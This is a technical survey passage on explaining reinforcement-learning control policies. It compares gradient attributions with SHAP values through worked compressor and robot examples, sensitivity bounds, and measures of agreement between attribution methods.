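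Another method, causal SHAP, fills in unknown inputs by treating the known inputs as if someone had set them, and lets effects spread only from causes to consequences. For example, setting a robot's joint angles moves its gripper, but changing the reading of the gripper's position does not move the joints. The coalition value becomes E[ f(X) | do(X_C = x_C) ], where "do" means the inputs are set by intervention.

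*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared this method with KernelSHAP, which computes marginal SHAP values, on a policy that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy has eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper. The researchers ran the trained policy on a real robot arm for 15 episodes. They explained its commands at three moments, as it pushed, grasped and pulled the lever, and used the remaining episodes as background data.

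Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. In the pulling event, the two distances accounted for over half of the total KernelSHAP magnitude for three of the four outputs. The joint angles and distances largely describe the same thing, the arm's position, but the researchers placed the joint angles earlier in the causal order. Causal SHAP passes credit back along that order, which would explain the difference.

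Remman and colleagues argue that the causal results match human intuition better, since a controller needs the positions of the joints it moves. But in the grasping event, causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall, which they call curious because grasping the lever should depend heavily on its position. The software also required a causal order they knew was partly wrong. They had to place the target angle somewhere in the order, although it affects no other input, and let the joint angles affect the gripper opening. The experiment covers only three moments and has no independent test of which inputs the policy used, so it can't settle which method is better, but it does show that the filling method can change the ranking on a real robot.

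### KernelSHAP step by step

KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method. It needs only the ability to run the policy, so it works for decision trees as well as neural networks. To explain one state, the software does the following:

1. It chooses a coalition, marking each input as known or unknown.
2. It copies the background data and overwrites the known inputs in every row with their values in the current state. The unknown inputs keep their background values.
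3. It runs the policy on every row and averages the commands to obtain the coalition value.
4. It repeats these steps for many coalitions.
5. It fits the linear formula g(z) = φ₀ + Σⱼ φⱼzⱼ to the coalition values, where zⱼ is 1 if input j is known and 0 if it is unknown. The coefficients φⱼ are the SHAP values.

The fit is a least-squares regression in which a coalition of k inputs has the weight

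(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) · k · (n − k) ].

With eight inputs, a coalition of one or seven inputs gets 20 times the weight of a coalition of four. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so the fitted formula must match the average command and the actual command exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights reproduce Shapley's formula.

The method works even if no linear formula fits the policy exactly. In the example with forecasts A and B, the coalition values for A and B alone are 0.5 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9, but the two SHAP values must add up to 0.5. The closest fit lowers each coalition value by 0.2, which gives SHAP values of 0.3 and 0.2 again.

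Each additional input doubles the number of coalitions, so 8 inputs have 256 coalitions and 27 have about 134 million. The SHAP library's documentation gives a default of 2n + 2,048 evaluations per state for n inputs, which is enough to include every coalition for a policy with up to 11 inputs. Policies with more inputs require sampling. According to its *Kernel SHAP* documentation, the R package kernelshap computes exact values by default for up to eight inputs. These values are exact only for the chosen background data, so a poor choice would still give a misleading result.

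Another default setting can distort rankings for policies with more than ten inputs. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library's KernelSHAP selects only ten inputs for each state and gives the rest a score of zero. For a walking robot with 17 inputs, at least seven would score zero in every state, even if the policy used all 17.

### How much background data is enough

Step 3 averages over the background data, so the SHAP values depend on which states the data contains. Suppose an analyst explains the compressor state p = −0.05, d = 0.9 with a single background state, p = 0.08, d = 0.6. Pressure then receives 0.26 and the forecast 0.18, which reverses their order. Using more background states makes such reversals less likely but requires more computation.

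Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the choice of background states affects SHAP values for a simulated lunar lander and five simulated swimming or walking robots. For each task, they collected states from ten episodes of a trained policy, about 1,700 for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to between 1 and 1,000 background states, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. They then computed SHAP values for 1,000 other states and repeated each run five times.

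The error in the SHAP values was their root mean squared difference from the values computed with 1,000 background states, in units of each action's standard deviation. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/N^b, where N is the number of background states. The table gives the fitted b for each task. A larger b means the error fell faster as N increased.

| Task | Inputs | Actuators | b, random sampling | b, clustering |
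|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

With random sampling, b is close to ½, as expected for an average of independent draws, so quadrupling the number of background states roughly halves the error. Clustering usually did better because the centres represent the whole collection more evenly. In the fitted curves for the swimmer, the error with ten background states is about 0.10 for sampling and 0.02 for clustering. The advantage was smaller for the robots with more inputs. In Ant, clustering about halved the error but did not make it fall faster.

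Some SHAP calculations took hours, while clustering took tens of seconds at most. At the SHAP library's default settings, explaining 1,000 Ant states with 1,000 background states would take about two billion runs of the policy. Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that clustering is generally preferable and that five background states were sufficient. Their standard for "sufficient" is lenient. It requires the error to be substantially smaller than the typical spread of the SHAP values, but an error that small could still rank two inputs with similar scores in the wrong order.

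The experiment also measures only how quickly marginal SHAP values stabilize. All its background states came from the same policy's episodes, so it can't show the effect of unsuitable background data. If an engineer drew the compressor's background data only from night shifts with an average forecast of 0.1, the forecast's SHAP value in the example would be 0.48 instead of 0.24, however many nights the data covered. Software may also reduce the background data further. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the SHAP library has logged a message when it does this, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

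### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) describes sampling methods such as KernelSHAP as slow or high in variance. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are faster for neural networks because they use the network's internal structure, but both rely on gradients or similar quantities.

DeepSHAP compares the current state with one background state at a time. For each nonlinear unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. If the input to a ReLU rises from −1 in the background state to 3 in the current one, the output rises from 0 to 3, so the ratio is ¾. Ordinary backpropagation would use the slope at 3, which is 1. DeepSHAP carries these ratios back through the layers with the chain rule, then multiplies the result for each input by the difference between that input's current and background values. It averages these products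 over the background states to get each input's score. The SHAP documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 background states.

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines instead of using just one. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives the formula as

φⱼ = E[ (sⱼ − zⱼ) · ∂π/∂sⱼ at the point z + t(s − z) ],

where z is a random background state and t is a random number between 0 and 1. In each draw, the software picks a background state and a random point on the straight line from it to the current state. It computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the distance between the two states along each input. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that the scores add up to the current output minus the average output over the baselines, as SHAP values do.

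Scores with the correct sum can still differ from SHAP values. In the example with forecasts A = 0.5 and B = 0.4, A is larger than B all along the line from zero, so the gradient is always 1 for A and 0 for B. GradientSHAP therefore gives A 0.5 and B 0, whereas Shapley's formula gives A 0.3 and B 0.2. DeepSHAP also gives 0.5 and 0 if the network computes the maximum as B + ReLU(A − B). According to Captum's *GradientShap* documentation, the method approximates SHAP values by assuming that inputs are independent and the explanation model is linear. An analyst who compares plain gradients with GradientSHAP is thus partly comparing gradients with themselves, and KernelSHAP gives a more independent comparison.

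By default, Captum uses 5 random draws and sets every baseline input to zero if the user supplies no baseline. The SHAP library uses 200 draws by default and requires background data. For the compressor state in the example, the forecast's true score is 0.24. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 with 5 draws from the full range of states and about 0.01 with 200. With Captum's zero baseline, the forecast scores 0.54, because the calculation compares the present command with the command at zero forecast demand instead of the average command.

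A single baseline can be the right choice for comparing two specific cases. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on economic forecasting models, notes that a broad set of baselines explains how a run differs from an average reference, not how it differs from another particular run. An engineer who wants to know why the compressor is running harder than it was at the same time yesterday should use yesterday's state as the only baseline.

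### Learning to predict SHAP values

Repeating the whole SHAP calculation for every state in a long run is inefficient. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train neural networks to predict the values. Their method, FastSVERL, also makes conditional SHAP more practical because it does not have to search the data for states that match each coalition.

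One network learns the coalition values. It is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities in states that the policy visited, after a random selection of each state's inputs has been replaced by a number that never occurs in real data. Many states look identical once some of their inputs are hidden, so the network can't predict the probabilities for each one exactly. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the probabilities over those states, which is the conditional coalition value. Feeding the replacement number to the policy would not work, because the policy was not trained to treat it as a hidden input.

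A separate network learns to output the SHAP values of all inputs for any state and action. Training minimizes the same weighted least-squares loss that KernelSHAP minimizes for one state, averaged over many states. The predicted values may not add up to the correct total, so a final step divides the remaining error equally among the inputs. If the network predicted 0.08 for pressure and 0.20 for the forecast in the compressor example, the sum would be 0.06 below the correct total of 0.34, and the correction would raise the values to 0.11 and 0.23. This step restores efficiency but does not ensure nullity, because an input whose true SHAP value is zero receives the same share of the error as any other.

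Beechey and Şimşek prove that sufficiently flexible networks would recover the exact values if training found the best possible solution. Real training may not find that solution, and the explanation then contains the errors of two additional networks. For a policy with few inputs, an analyst could check the networks' predictions against a direct calculation in a sample of states. The method's main advantage is that the networks can keep learning as the policy changes, whereas a sampling method has to start again after every update.

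### Combining several actuators

As with gradients, each actuator has its own set of scores. In the swimmer, for example, Engelhardt and colleagues found that the sideways velocity of the robot's tip had the largest effect on one rotor and only a marginal effect on the other. To obtain one score per input, they compute the global importance for each of the A actuators, divide it by the standard deviation σ of that actuator's command, and average the results:

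FIⱼ = (1/A) Σₐ FIⱼ,ₐ / σ(a).

The division keeps an actuator with a wide range from dominating the average, and it can change the ranking. Suppose the compressor plant has a second, small compressor whose command varies much less than the main one's.

| Input | Main compressor (σ = 0.2) | Small compressor (σ = 0.02) | Plain average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.0575 | 0.625 |
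| Forecast | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.0775 | 0.5 |

The forecast ranks first in the plain average, and pressure ranks first in the normalised average. Normalising makes sense if both commands matter equally to the task, as they may for the joints of a walking robot. If only the total air supply matters, normalising gives the small compressor too much influence. In that case the analyst can explain the total command instead, as with gradients. By linearity, the total's SHAP values are the sums of the signed values for the separate commands.

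Engelhardt and colleagues also warn that a sudden change in an input's SHAP value during an episode may not mean that the input's role has changed. For one swimmer rotor, the SHAP value of the tip velocity switched abruptly from strongly positive to strongly negative at the same moment that the rotor's command changed sign. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the command and its average, so when the command jumps, the SHAP value of an input with a large share of that difference has to jump too.

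## Why the two methods can rank inputs differently

Gradients and SHAP values can rank a policy's inputs differently even when the software computes both correctly. For a linear policy with independent inputs, the difference comes entirely from how much each input varies, and rescaling the gradients to account for this largely removes it. Policies that switch abruptly or combine inputs can produce disagreements that rescaling doesn't remove. If the inputs are independent and the policy is continuous, though, an input with a small root-mean-square gradient can't have large SHAP values.

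### Slope and spread

In a linear policy, the gradient for input j is its weight w_j, and the marginal SHAP value is that weight times the input's deviation from its mean. Global importance is therefore

|w_j| × (average distance of s_j from its mean).

In the compressor policy a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d, where p is the pressure error and d is the forecast, the gradients have magnitudes 2 and 0.6, so gradient attribution ranks the pressure error first. SHAP also takes into account how far each input lies from its mean, which is 0.05 on average for the pressure error and 0.25 for the forecast. The global SHAP importances are therefore 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which rank the forecast first.

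A change in the plant can reverse the SHAP order while the policy stays the same. Suppose the pressure error p is uniform on −h to h. Its average distance from the mean is h/2 and its gradient is 2, so its global importance is h, while the forecast's remains 0.15. The two inputs tie at h = 0.15, and pressure ranks first when h is larger. These figures are for the command before the actuator limits apply, because the command can leave the range 0 to 1 once h exceeds 0.1. A faulty valve that let the pressure error swing between −0.2 and 0.2 would put pressure first, although its gradient would still be 2.

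The same problem occurs in simulation models. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) tested a formula for how far a river overflows its dyke, with eight independent inputs. They ranked the inputs by mean-square derivative and, as a reference, by total Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or together with others. The river's maximum annual flow had the highest index, 0.35, but only the seventh-highest mean-square derivative, because flow varies over thousands of cubic metres per second and one more cubic metre per second barely changes the overflow. Spread can also affect the index when inputs have the same units. Dyke height and bank level are both in metres, and the formula subtracts each of them directly, so their slopes are equal. The index was 0.28 for dyke height, which ranged over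 two metres, and 0.04 for bank level, which ranged over one metre and stayed mostly near the middle.

When a function is linear and its inputs are independent, multiplying the absolute value of each gradient by the input's standard deviation ranks the inputs in the same order as SHAP. Owen and Prieur (2016) show in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that each input then contributes w_j² times its own variance to the variance of the output, where w_j is the gradient for that input. Changing an input's units doesn't change this contribution. Its square root, |w_j| times the standard deviation, is the root-mean-square SHAP value.

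Global importance is usually calculated by averaging absolute values instead of squares, so a small gap remains. Suppose the compressor policy has another input, with a weight of 2, that equals 1 in the 1 percent of states where a certain event occurs and 0 in all others.

| Score | Pressure | Forecast | Rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × standard deviation | 0.115 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| Root-mean-square SHAP value | 0.115 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
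| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The rare event ranks first by the rescaled gradient and last by the usual SHAP score, only because the two scores use different averages. Squaring gives more weight to the few states where the event changes the command a lot, so an engineer who cares about rare, large commands has reason to prefer it.

### Switches inside the policy

Rescaling can't help when inputs have the same spread. Take a policy with two independent inputs x and y, both uniform on −1 to 1:

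a = clip(10x, −1, 1) + 1.2y,

where clip holds 10x between −1 and 1. The command climbs steeply as x passes from −0.1 to 0.1 and does not respond to x elsewhere.

The slope for x is 10 in a tenth of the states and zero in the rest, so its mean gradient is 1.0. The mean gradient for y is 1.2, so y ranks first by gradient. The SHAP value of x is clip(10x, −1, 1), because that term averages zero. Its absolute value is 1 in 90 percent of states and averages 0.5 in the other 10 percent, so its mean is 0.95. The mean absolute SHAP value of y is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so x ranks first by SHAP.

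Both scores are correct. A small error in the reading of x rarely affects this policy, but replacing x with an unrelated value usually affects it a great deal.

Making the ramp steeper moves the policy closer to a pure switch. The table shows the effect on the scores for x. The scores for y stay at 1.2 for both gradient averages and 0.6 for SHAP.

| Slope of the ramp | States on the ramp | Mean absolute gradient | Root-mean-square gradient | Mean absolute SHAP value |
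|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 10 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 32 | 0.9995 |

As the ramp gets steeper, it covers proportionally fewer states, so the mean absolute gradient stays the same. The root-mean-square gradient keeps rising and, like SHAP, ranks x first in every row. Two gradient rankings of the same policy can therefore disagree.

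Steep ramps also cause a sampling problem. With a slope of 1,000, only one state in a thousand lies on the ramp. If an analyst draws 800 random states, the number Bezold and colleagues used for their gradients, the chance that all of them miss the ramp is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. The estimated gradient for x is then exactly zero, and x looks irrelevant. If one state lands on the ramp, which happens about 36 percent of the time, the estimate is 1,000/800 = 1.25, and x ranks above y. A sample of this size can never give the true mean of 1.0. SHAP values computed on the same 800 states are close to 1 every time, because almost every state shows the effect of x.

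Such switches can form in a network's hidden layers, so differentiating the raw output before the actuator limit doesn't necessarily reveal them. Comparing the commands at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 would reveal the switch between them. Switches also occur in real controllers. When Bezold and colleagues swept the demand forecast through its range, the commands of their three-compressor policies jumped in steps.

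The two methods can agree when both inputs act through the same switch. Suppose the command is 1 when x + 0.5y is positive and −1 when it is negative, with a very steep ramp in between. The mean gradients are 1.0 for x and 0.5 for y, and the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.80 and 0.28, so both methods rank x first. The rankings can conflict when one input acts through a switch and another has a smooth effect.

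### How often trained policies run at their limits

Control theory has a name for policies that use only extreme commands: bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why reinforcement learning would produce them. Their argument covers systems whose rate of change depends linearly on the action, with the action a limited to −1 to 1. At each moment, the best action maximises

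m·a − c(a),

where c(a) is the cost of the action and m measures how much pushing the system in the positive direction now would improve the rest of the run. If actions cost nothing, this is a straight line in a, and its maximum is at one end: full power in one direction or the other. If the cost is |a|, the best action is full power when m is larger than 1 in size and zero when it is smaller. If the cost is a², the maximum can lie at an intermediate action, and the best command generally varies smoothly.

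Many standard test problems do not penalize actions. Of the eight simulated tasks that Seyde and colleagues classify, six have rewards that depend only on the state. They trained policies with ordinary Gaussian action distributions and sorted the actions from a 1,000-step run into 11 bins per actuator. The policies consistently chose extreme actions, most clearly for a spinning finger, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. In the cart-pole task, the policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to balance it.

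To test how much the intermediate actions mattered, the researchers also trained policies that could choose only the two extremes. These generally performed about as well as the Gaussian policies across four training algorithms. The researchers then trained two-action policies to imitate finished Gaussian policies, and the imitators did well on every task except a walking humanoid. Penalizing large or abrupt actions made the commands smaller and smoother, but it also lowered the four-legged robot's performance on the original reward.

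The pole-and-cart policy suggests how saturation could make the two methods rank inputs differently. During the swing, the command is at a limit most of the time and its gradient is at or near zero, so the mean gradient would come mostly from the balancing phase and the moments of switching. SHAP values must sum to the difference between the command and its average, so they would be largest during the swing. An input that matters in only one phase could therefore rank high by one method and low by the other.

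These results come from simulated robots, so they don't give a saturation rate for industrial plants. Running a compressor also has an electricity cost, and whether that discourages extreme commands depends on how power rises with output. An engineer can measure the saturation rate by calculating the fraction of steps in a recorded run where the command is within, say, 1 percent of a limit.

### Interactions between inputs

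When a command depends on two inputs jointly, an attribution method needs a convention for dividing their joint effect. For example, suppose f = x·y² and both inputs have a baseline of zero. Changing either input alone leaves f at zero, so the whole output appears only when the second input is also set to its actual value. Shapley's formula averages over the two possible orders, and each input comes second in one of them, so each receives ½xy².

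Along the straight line that integrated gradients follow, the inputs are αx and αy, with α running from 0 to 1. The scores are

x: x ∫₀¹ (αy)² dα = ⅓xy²

y: y ∫₀¹ 2(αx)(αy) dα = ⅔xy².

The method assigns y twice as much credit as x because the output depends on the square of y, which makes the slope for y steeper along the line. The plain gradients at x = y = 1 have the same ratio, 1 for x and 2 for y.

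When two inputs have equal SHAP values, a small change to the function can rank one above the other. Adding 0.1x to xy², for example, gives SHAP values of 0.6 for x and 0.5 for y at x = y = 1. Integrated gradients give 0.43 and 0.67, the opposite order. The policy itself does not determine which division is right. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices about how to divide the output among the inputs, including the path and the meaning given to an absent input.

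With a full set of background states instead of a single baseline, the calculation needs a way to separate joint effects from individual ones. The functional analysis of variance (ANOVA) does this by writing the policy as a sum of terms:

f = f₀ + Σ f_j(s_j) + Σ f_jk(s_j, s_k) + …

Here f₀ is the average command, f_j is the effect of input j alone, f_jk is what inputs j and k add jointly beyond their separate effects, and so on. If the inputs are independent, every term after f₀ averages to zero over each of its inputs, and the terms are uncorrelated.

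When inputs are independent, an input's SHAP value is the sum of all terms that contain it, each divided by the number of inputs in the term (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026). The proof in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) shows why. A joint term averages to zero until all its inputs are known, so the last input to become known gets all the credit for the term, and each input is equally likely to be last.

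For f = xy², with x and y independent and uniform on −1 to 1, this rule completely reverses the ranking. The average of y² is ⅓, so x alone has the effect x/3. The input y alone has no effect, because x averages 0. The joint term is x(y² − ⅓), and the rule gives each input half of it.

| Score | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.17 | 0.06 |

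Gradient attribution ranks y first, while SHAP ranks x first by a wide margin. In a controller, x might be a position error that sets the direction of the command, and y a speed that sets its strength. SHAP gives x extra credit because knowing the error alone is enough to predict the command's direction.

We would have to test trained policies to learn how often their interactions are this strong. Ferrere and colleagues found that terms with one or two inputs often captured most of the variation in the output of models for tabular data. But a policy could still contain a few strong pairs like the one above, and two-input terms are enough to reverse a ranking.

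### A limit on the disagreement

Despite these conflicts, gradients do constrain SHAP values when the inputs are independent. The argument has three steps.

1. Square the SHAP value of input j and average over states. Because the ANOVA terms are uncorrelated, the result is the sum of the variances of all terms containing j, each divided by the square of its number of inputs. Leaving out the division can only make the sum larger. The larger sum is the total effect T_j, which equals the variance of the command when j varies and the other inputs stay fixed, averaged over the values of those other inputs.
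2. With the other inputs fixed, the command is a function of one variable. Poincaré's inequality says that the variance of such a function is at most a constant C_j times its mean-square slope. A curve can't wander far from its average without having a slope somewhere.
3. Averaging over the other inputs gives the complete bound:

E[φ_j²] ≤ T_j = E[Var(a | all inputs except j)] ≤ C_j · E[(∂a/∂s_j)²].

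The constant depends only on the input's distribution. It is (b − a)²/π² for an input distributed uniformly over a range from a to b, and the input's variance if the distribution is normal. Sobol and Kucherenko proved the second inequality for these two distributions (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*), and Lamboni and colleagues extended it to a large class of continuous distributions. Dividing T_j by the variance of the output gives the total Sobol index.

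The related Shapley effect applies Shapley's formula to the variance of the output instead of to one command at a time. It divides each term's variance by the number of inputs in that term, while the mean-square SHAP value divides by the square of that number. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, credits Art Owen with showing in 2014 that, for independent inputs, the Shapley effect is at most the total effect, T_j. Because the mean-square SHAP value is no larger than the Shapley effect, it is also at most T_j.

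Taking square roots puts the bound in the units of the command. The table shows the bound applied to the compressor policy and to x in the switching policy.

| Input | Root-mean-square SHAP value | Bound from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.115 | 0.127 |
| Forecast | 0.173 | 0.191 |
| x, with a ramp of slope 10 | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| x, with a ramp of slope 1,000 | 1.00 | 20 |

The bound is close for the linear policy and very loose for the steep switch. It also applies to the usual measure of global importance, because a mean absolute value never exceeds the root mean square.

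When input j is uniformly distributed, a simpler argument uses the gradient score G_j, the average absolute slope, to bound the mean absolute SHAP value. With the other inputs fixed, the total distance the command moves up and down as input j crosses its range is the width of the range times the average absolute slope. The command can't differ from its own average by more than that distance, so the mean absolute SHAP value is at most the width of the range times G_j. For pressure, the actual value is 0.10 and this bound is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is looser than the other bound.

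Neither bound holds in reverse, because an input can have large gradients and small SHAP values. Suppose a policy contains the term 0.01·sin(1000x), with x uniform on −1 to 1. The term's slope averages about 6.4 in absolute value, several times the slope for pressure in the compressor policy, yet x never moves the command by more than 0.01 from its average.

### Using the bound, and where it fails

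The bound is useful for ruling inputs out. If the bound for some valve position is 0.02 and the forecast's global importance is 0.15, the analyst knows that the valve position must rank below the forecast in SHAP without computing the valve position's SHAP values. Gradients take little enough computation to make this worthwhile. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, automatic differentiation gives all the derivatives at a state with at most four to six times the computation of one function evaluation, however many inputs there are.

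Lamboni and colleagues tested this use on a function with 20 inputs, only ten of which matter. The table gives the bound as a share of the output's variance, so any value above 1 is uninformative.

| Input | Total Sobol index | Bound from derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unimportant inputs | 0.004 or less | 0.014 or less |
| Input 9, the most important | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Input 3 | 0.17 | 8.0 |
| Input 5 | 0.06 | 1.5 |

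The bound correctly identified all ten unimportant inputs. But ranking the inputs by the bound would put input 3 first and input 5 second, even though input 5 is one of the weaker of the ten important inputs. Lamboni and colleagues suspect that the inputs' skewed distributions produced occasional extreme values with very large derivatives. Kucherenko and Iooss likewise conclude that small derivatives reliably identify unimportant inputs, but that the ranking of important inputs can be very different for highly nonlinear models.

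Agreement about the top-ranked input is therefore stronger evidence than agreement about the lowest-ranked ones. An input with a low gradient after suitable rescaling is mathematically guaranteed to have a low SHAP score, whereas the two methods could have ranked different inputs first.

The guarantee has conditions, and control policies can violate several of them. A policy whose output changes only in jumps, such as a decision tree, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere but can still have large SHAP values. Networks built from ReLU or tanh units are continuous, so they avoid this problem, but if the sampled states miss a steep ramp, the estimated bound is wrongly zero. The first step also requires uncorrelated ANOVA terms, which are lost when inputs are correlated. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) gives a three-input example in which a Shapley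 effect exceeds the total effect. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite constant C_j, according to *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024).

Gaps in the data are a more likely problem for a plant in closed loop. Many machines spend nearly all their time either idling or near full load and pass quickly between the two. Suppose the command is clip(10x, −1, 1) and x lies equally often between −1 and −0.1 and between 0.1 and 1, with only 0.1 percent of states in the gap. The slope is 10 in the gap and zero elsewhere, so the mean gradient is 0.01 and the root-mean-square gradient is 0.32, but the SHAP values are close to 1 in size.

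Poincaré's inequality still holds, but its constant grows when the distribution has a gap, with few states in the middle. Here the constant is at least 10, compared with 0.4 for a uniform input on the same range. An analyst who used 0.4 would calculate a bound of 0.20 and wrongly dismiss x. A histogram of each input shows whether it has such a gap. If it does, the analyst can compute the gradients on extra states inside the gap or compare the commands on either side of it.

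## How agreement is measured and how much of it has been found

Gradients and SHAP values can rank inputs differently, and how often they do so on trained models has to be measured. The result depends on the measure of agreement used, and it is hard to interpret unless we know what score two random rankings would get. Most measurements so far have been made on classifiers rather than control policies.

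### Six measures of agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To spot disagreement, the data scientists compared which inputs each method ranked highest, the order of the inputs and their signs. Nearly all of them thought the scores themselves could not be compared across methods.

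The researchers turned these answers into six measures. As an example, suppose a compressor policy has four inputs and the two methods give these scores in one state, with each gradient multiplied by the input's standard deviation:

| Input | Rescaled gradient | Rank | SHAP value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | −0.20 | 1 | +0.18 | 1 |
| Forecast | +0.15 | 2 | +0.09 | 3 |
| Air temperature | +0.08 | 3 | +0.02 | 4 |
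| Motor speed | −0.04 | 4 | −0.12 | 2 |

Four of the measures use only the k inputs with the largest absolute scores. The table below gives the results for k = 3, and its last column gives the average for two random rankings with random signs.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k inputs that the methods have in common | 0.67 | 0.75 |
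| Rank agreement | Share that they also put in the same position | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common that also have the same sign | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same position and sign | 0 | 0.13 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between an input's two ranks and n is the number of inputs | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of inputs that the methods put in the same order | 0.67 | 0.50 |

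An analyst could truthfully report an agreement score anywhere from 0 to 0.67 for this one state. The feature agreement of 0.67 is lower than random rankings would score on average.

The two measures that use signs are unsuitable for comparing plain gradients with SHAP values, because a gradient and a SHAP value can have opposite signs even when both are correct. In the two-input policy a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d, the gradient for the pressure error p is always −2. When the pressure is below its target, the SHAP value for p is positive, because low pressure raises the command above its average.

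### What random rankings would score

With few inputs, rankings often match by chance. Three inputs have six possible orders, so two random rankings match completely 1 time in 6. With seven inputs, a complete match happens 1 time in 5,040, but two random rankings agree on the top input 1 time in 7 and on the top two, in either order, 1 time in 21.

Two random rankings of n inputs have an average feature agreement of k/n. If k is 5 and n is 7, the average is 0.71, and feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five inputs out of seven share at least three. Their average rank agreement is 1/n, whatever the value of k.

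Unused inputs raise agreement further. Suppose a policy uses three of its seven inputs, and both methods rank the four unused ones last. Even if each method ordered the inputs at random within these two groups, the Spearman correlation between the methods would average 0.75. A high correlation across all inputs may therefore show only that both methods can identify inputs that do nothing. To test whether the methods agree about the important inputs, an analyst should calculate the correlation for those inputs alone.

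### Single states and averages

Two methods can produce the same global ranking while disagreeing in every state. Suppose a policy spends half its time in start-up and half in steady running, with these absolute scores:

| | Gradient: pressure | Gradient: forecast | SHAP: pressure | SHAP: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Steady running | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

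The averages agree perfectly, but the methods disagree on the top-ranked input in both phases. The pole-and-cart policy could produce a similar pattern, because its commands are extreme in one phase and small in the other.

The two methods can also agree in each phase but disagree when their scores are averaged across phases. In start-up, for example, the gradient scores for pressure and forecast might be 10 and 1, and the SHAP scores 2 and 1. In steady running, the gradient scores might be 1 and 2, and the SHAP scores 1 and 10. Both methods would then rank pressure first in start-up and the forecast first in steady running, but the gradient averages would rank pressure first overall and the SHAP averages would rank the forecast first.

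Krishna and colleagues calculate agreement for each prediction and then average the results, which avoids both problems. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the agreement between two global rankings.

### Results for classifiers

Neely and colleagues had already used a rank correlation to show that several attribution methods disagree (*Order in the Court*, 2021). Krishna and colleagues used their wider set of measures to compare six methods on classifiers for tables, text and images: KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input.

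Of these, tables are the most similar to a controller's sensor readings. One dataset describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven inputs, such as age and number of prior crimes, and the models predict whether a commercial algorithm rates a defendant as high-risk. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Sampling noise probably didn't cause this, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores settled, and their KernelSHAP runs covered all 128 coalitions of the seven inputs.

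Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed strongly with each other. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure contribution, also agreed strongly with each other, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. For a linear function, the two methods in each group give identical scores if integrated gradients start from a zero baseline. Much of the measured disagreement could therefore come from comparing sensitivity with contribution.

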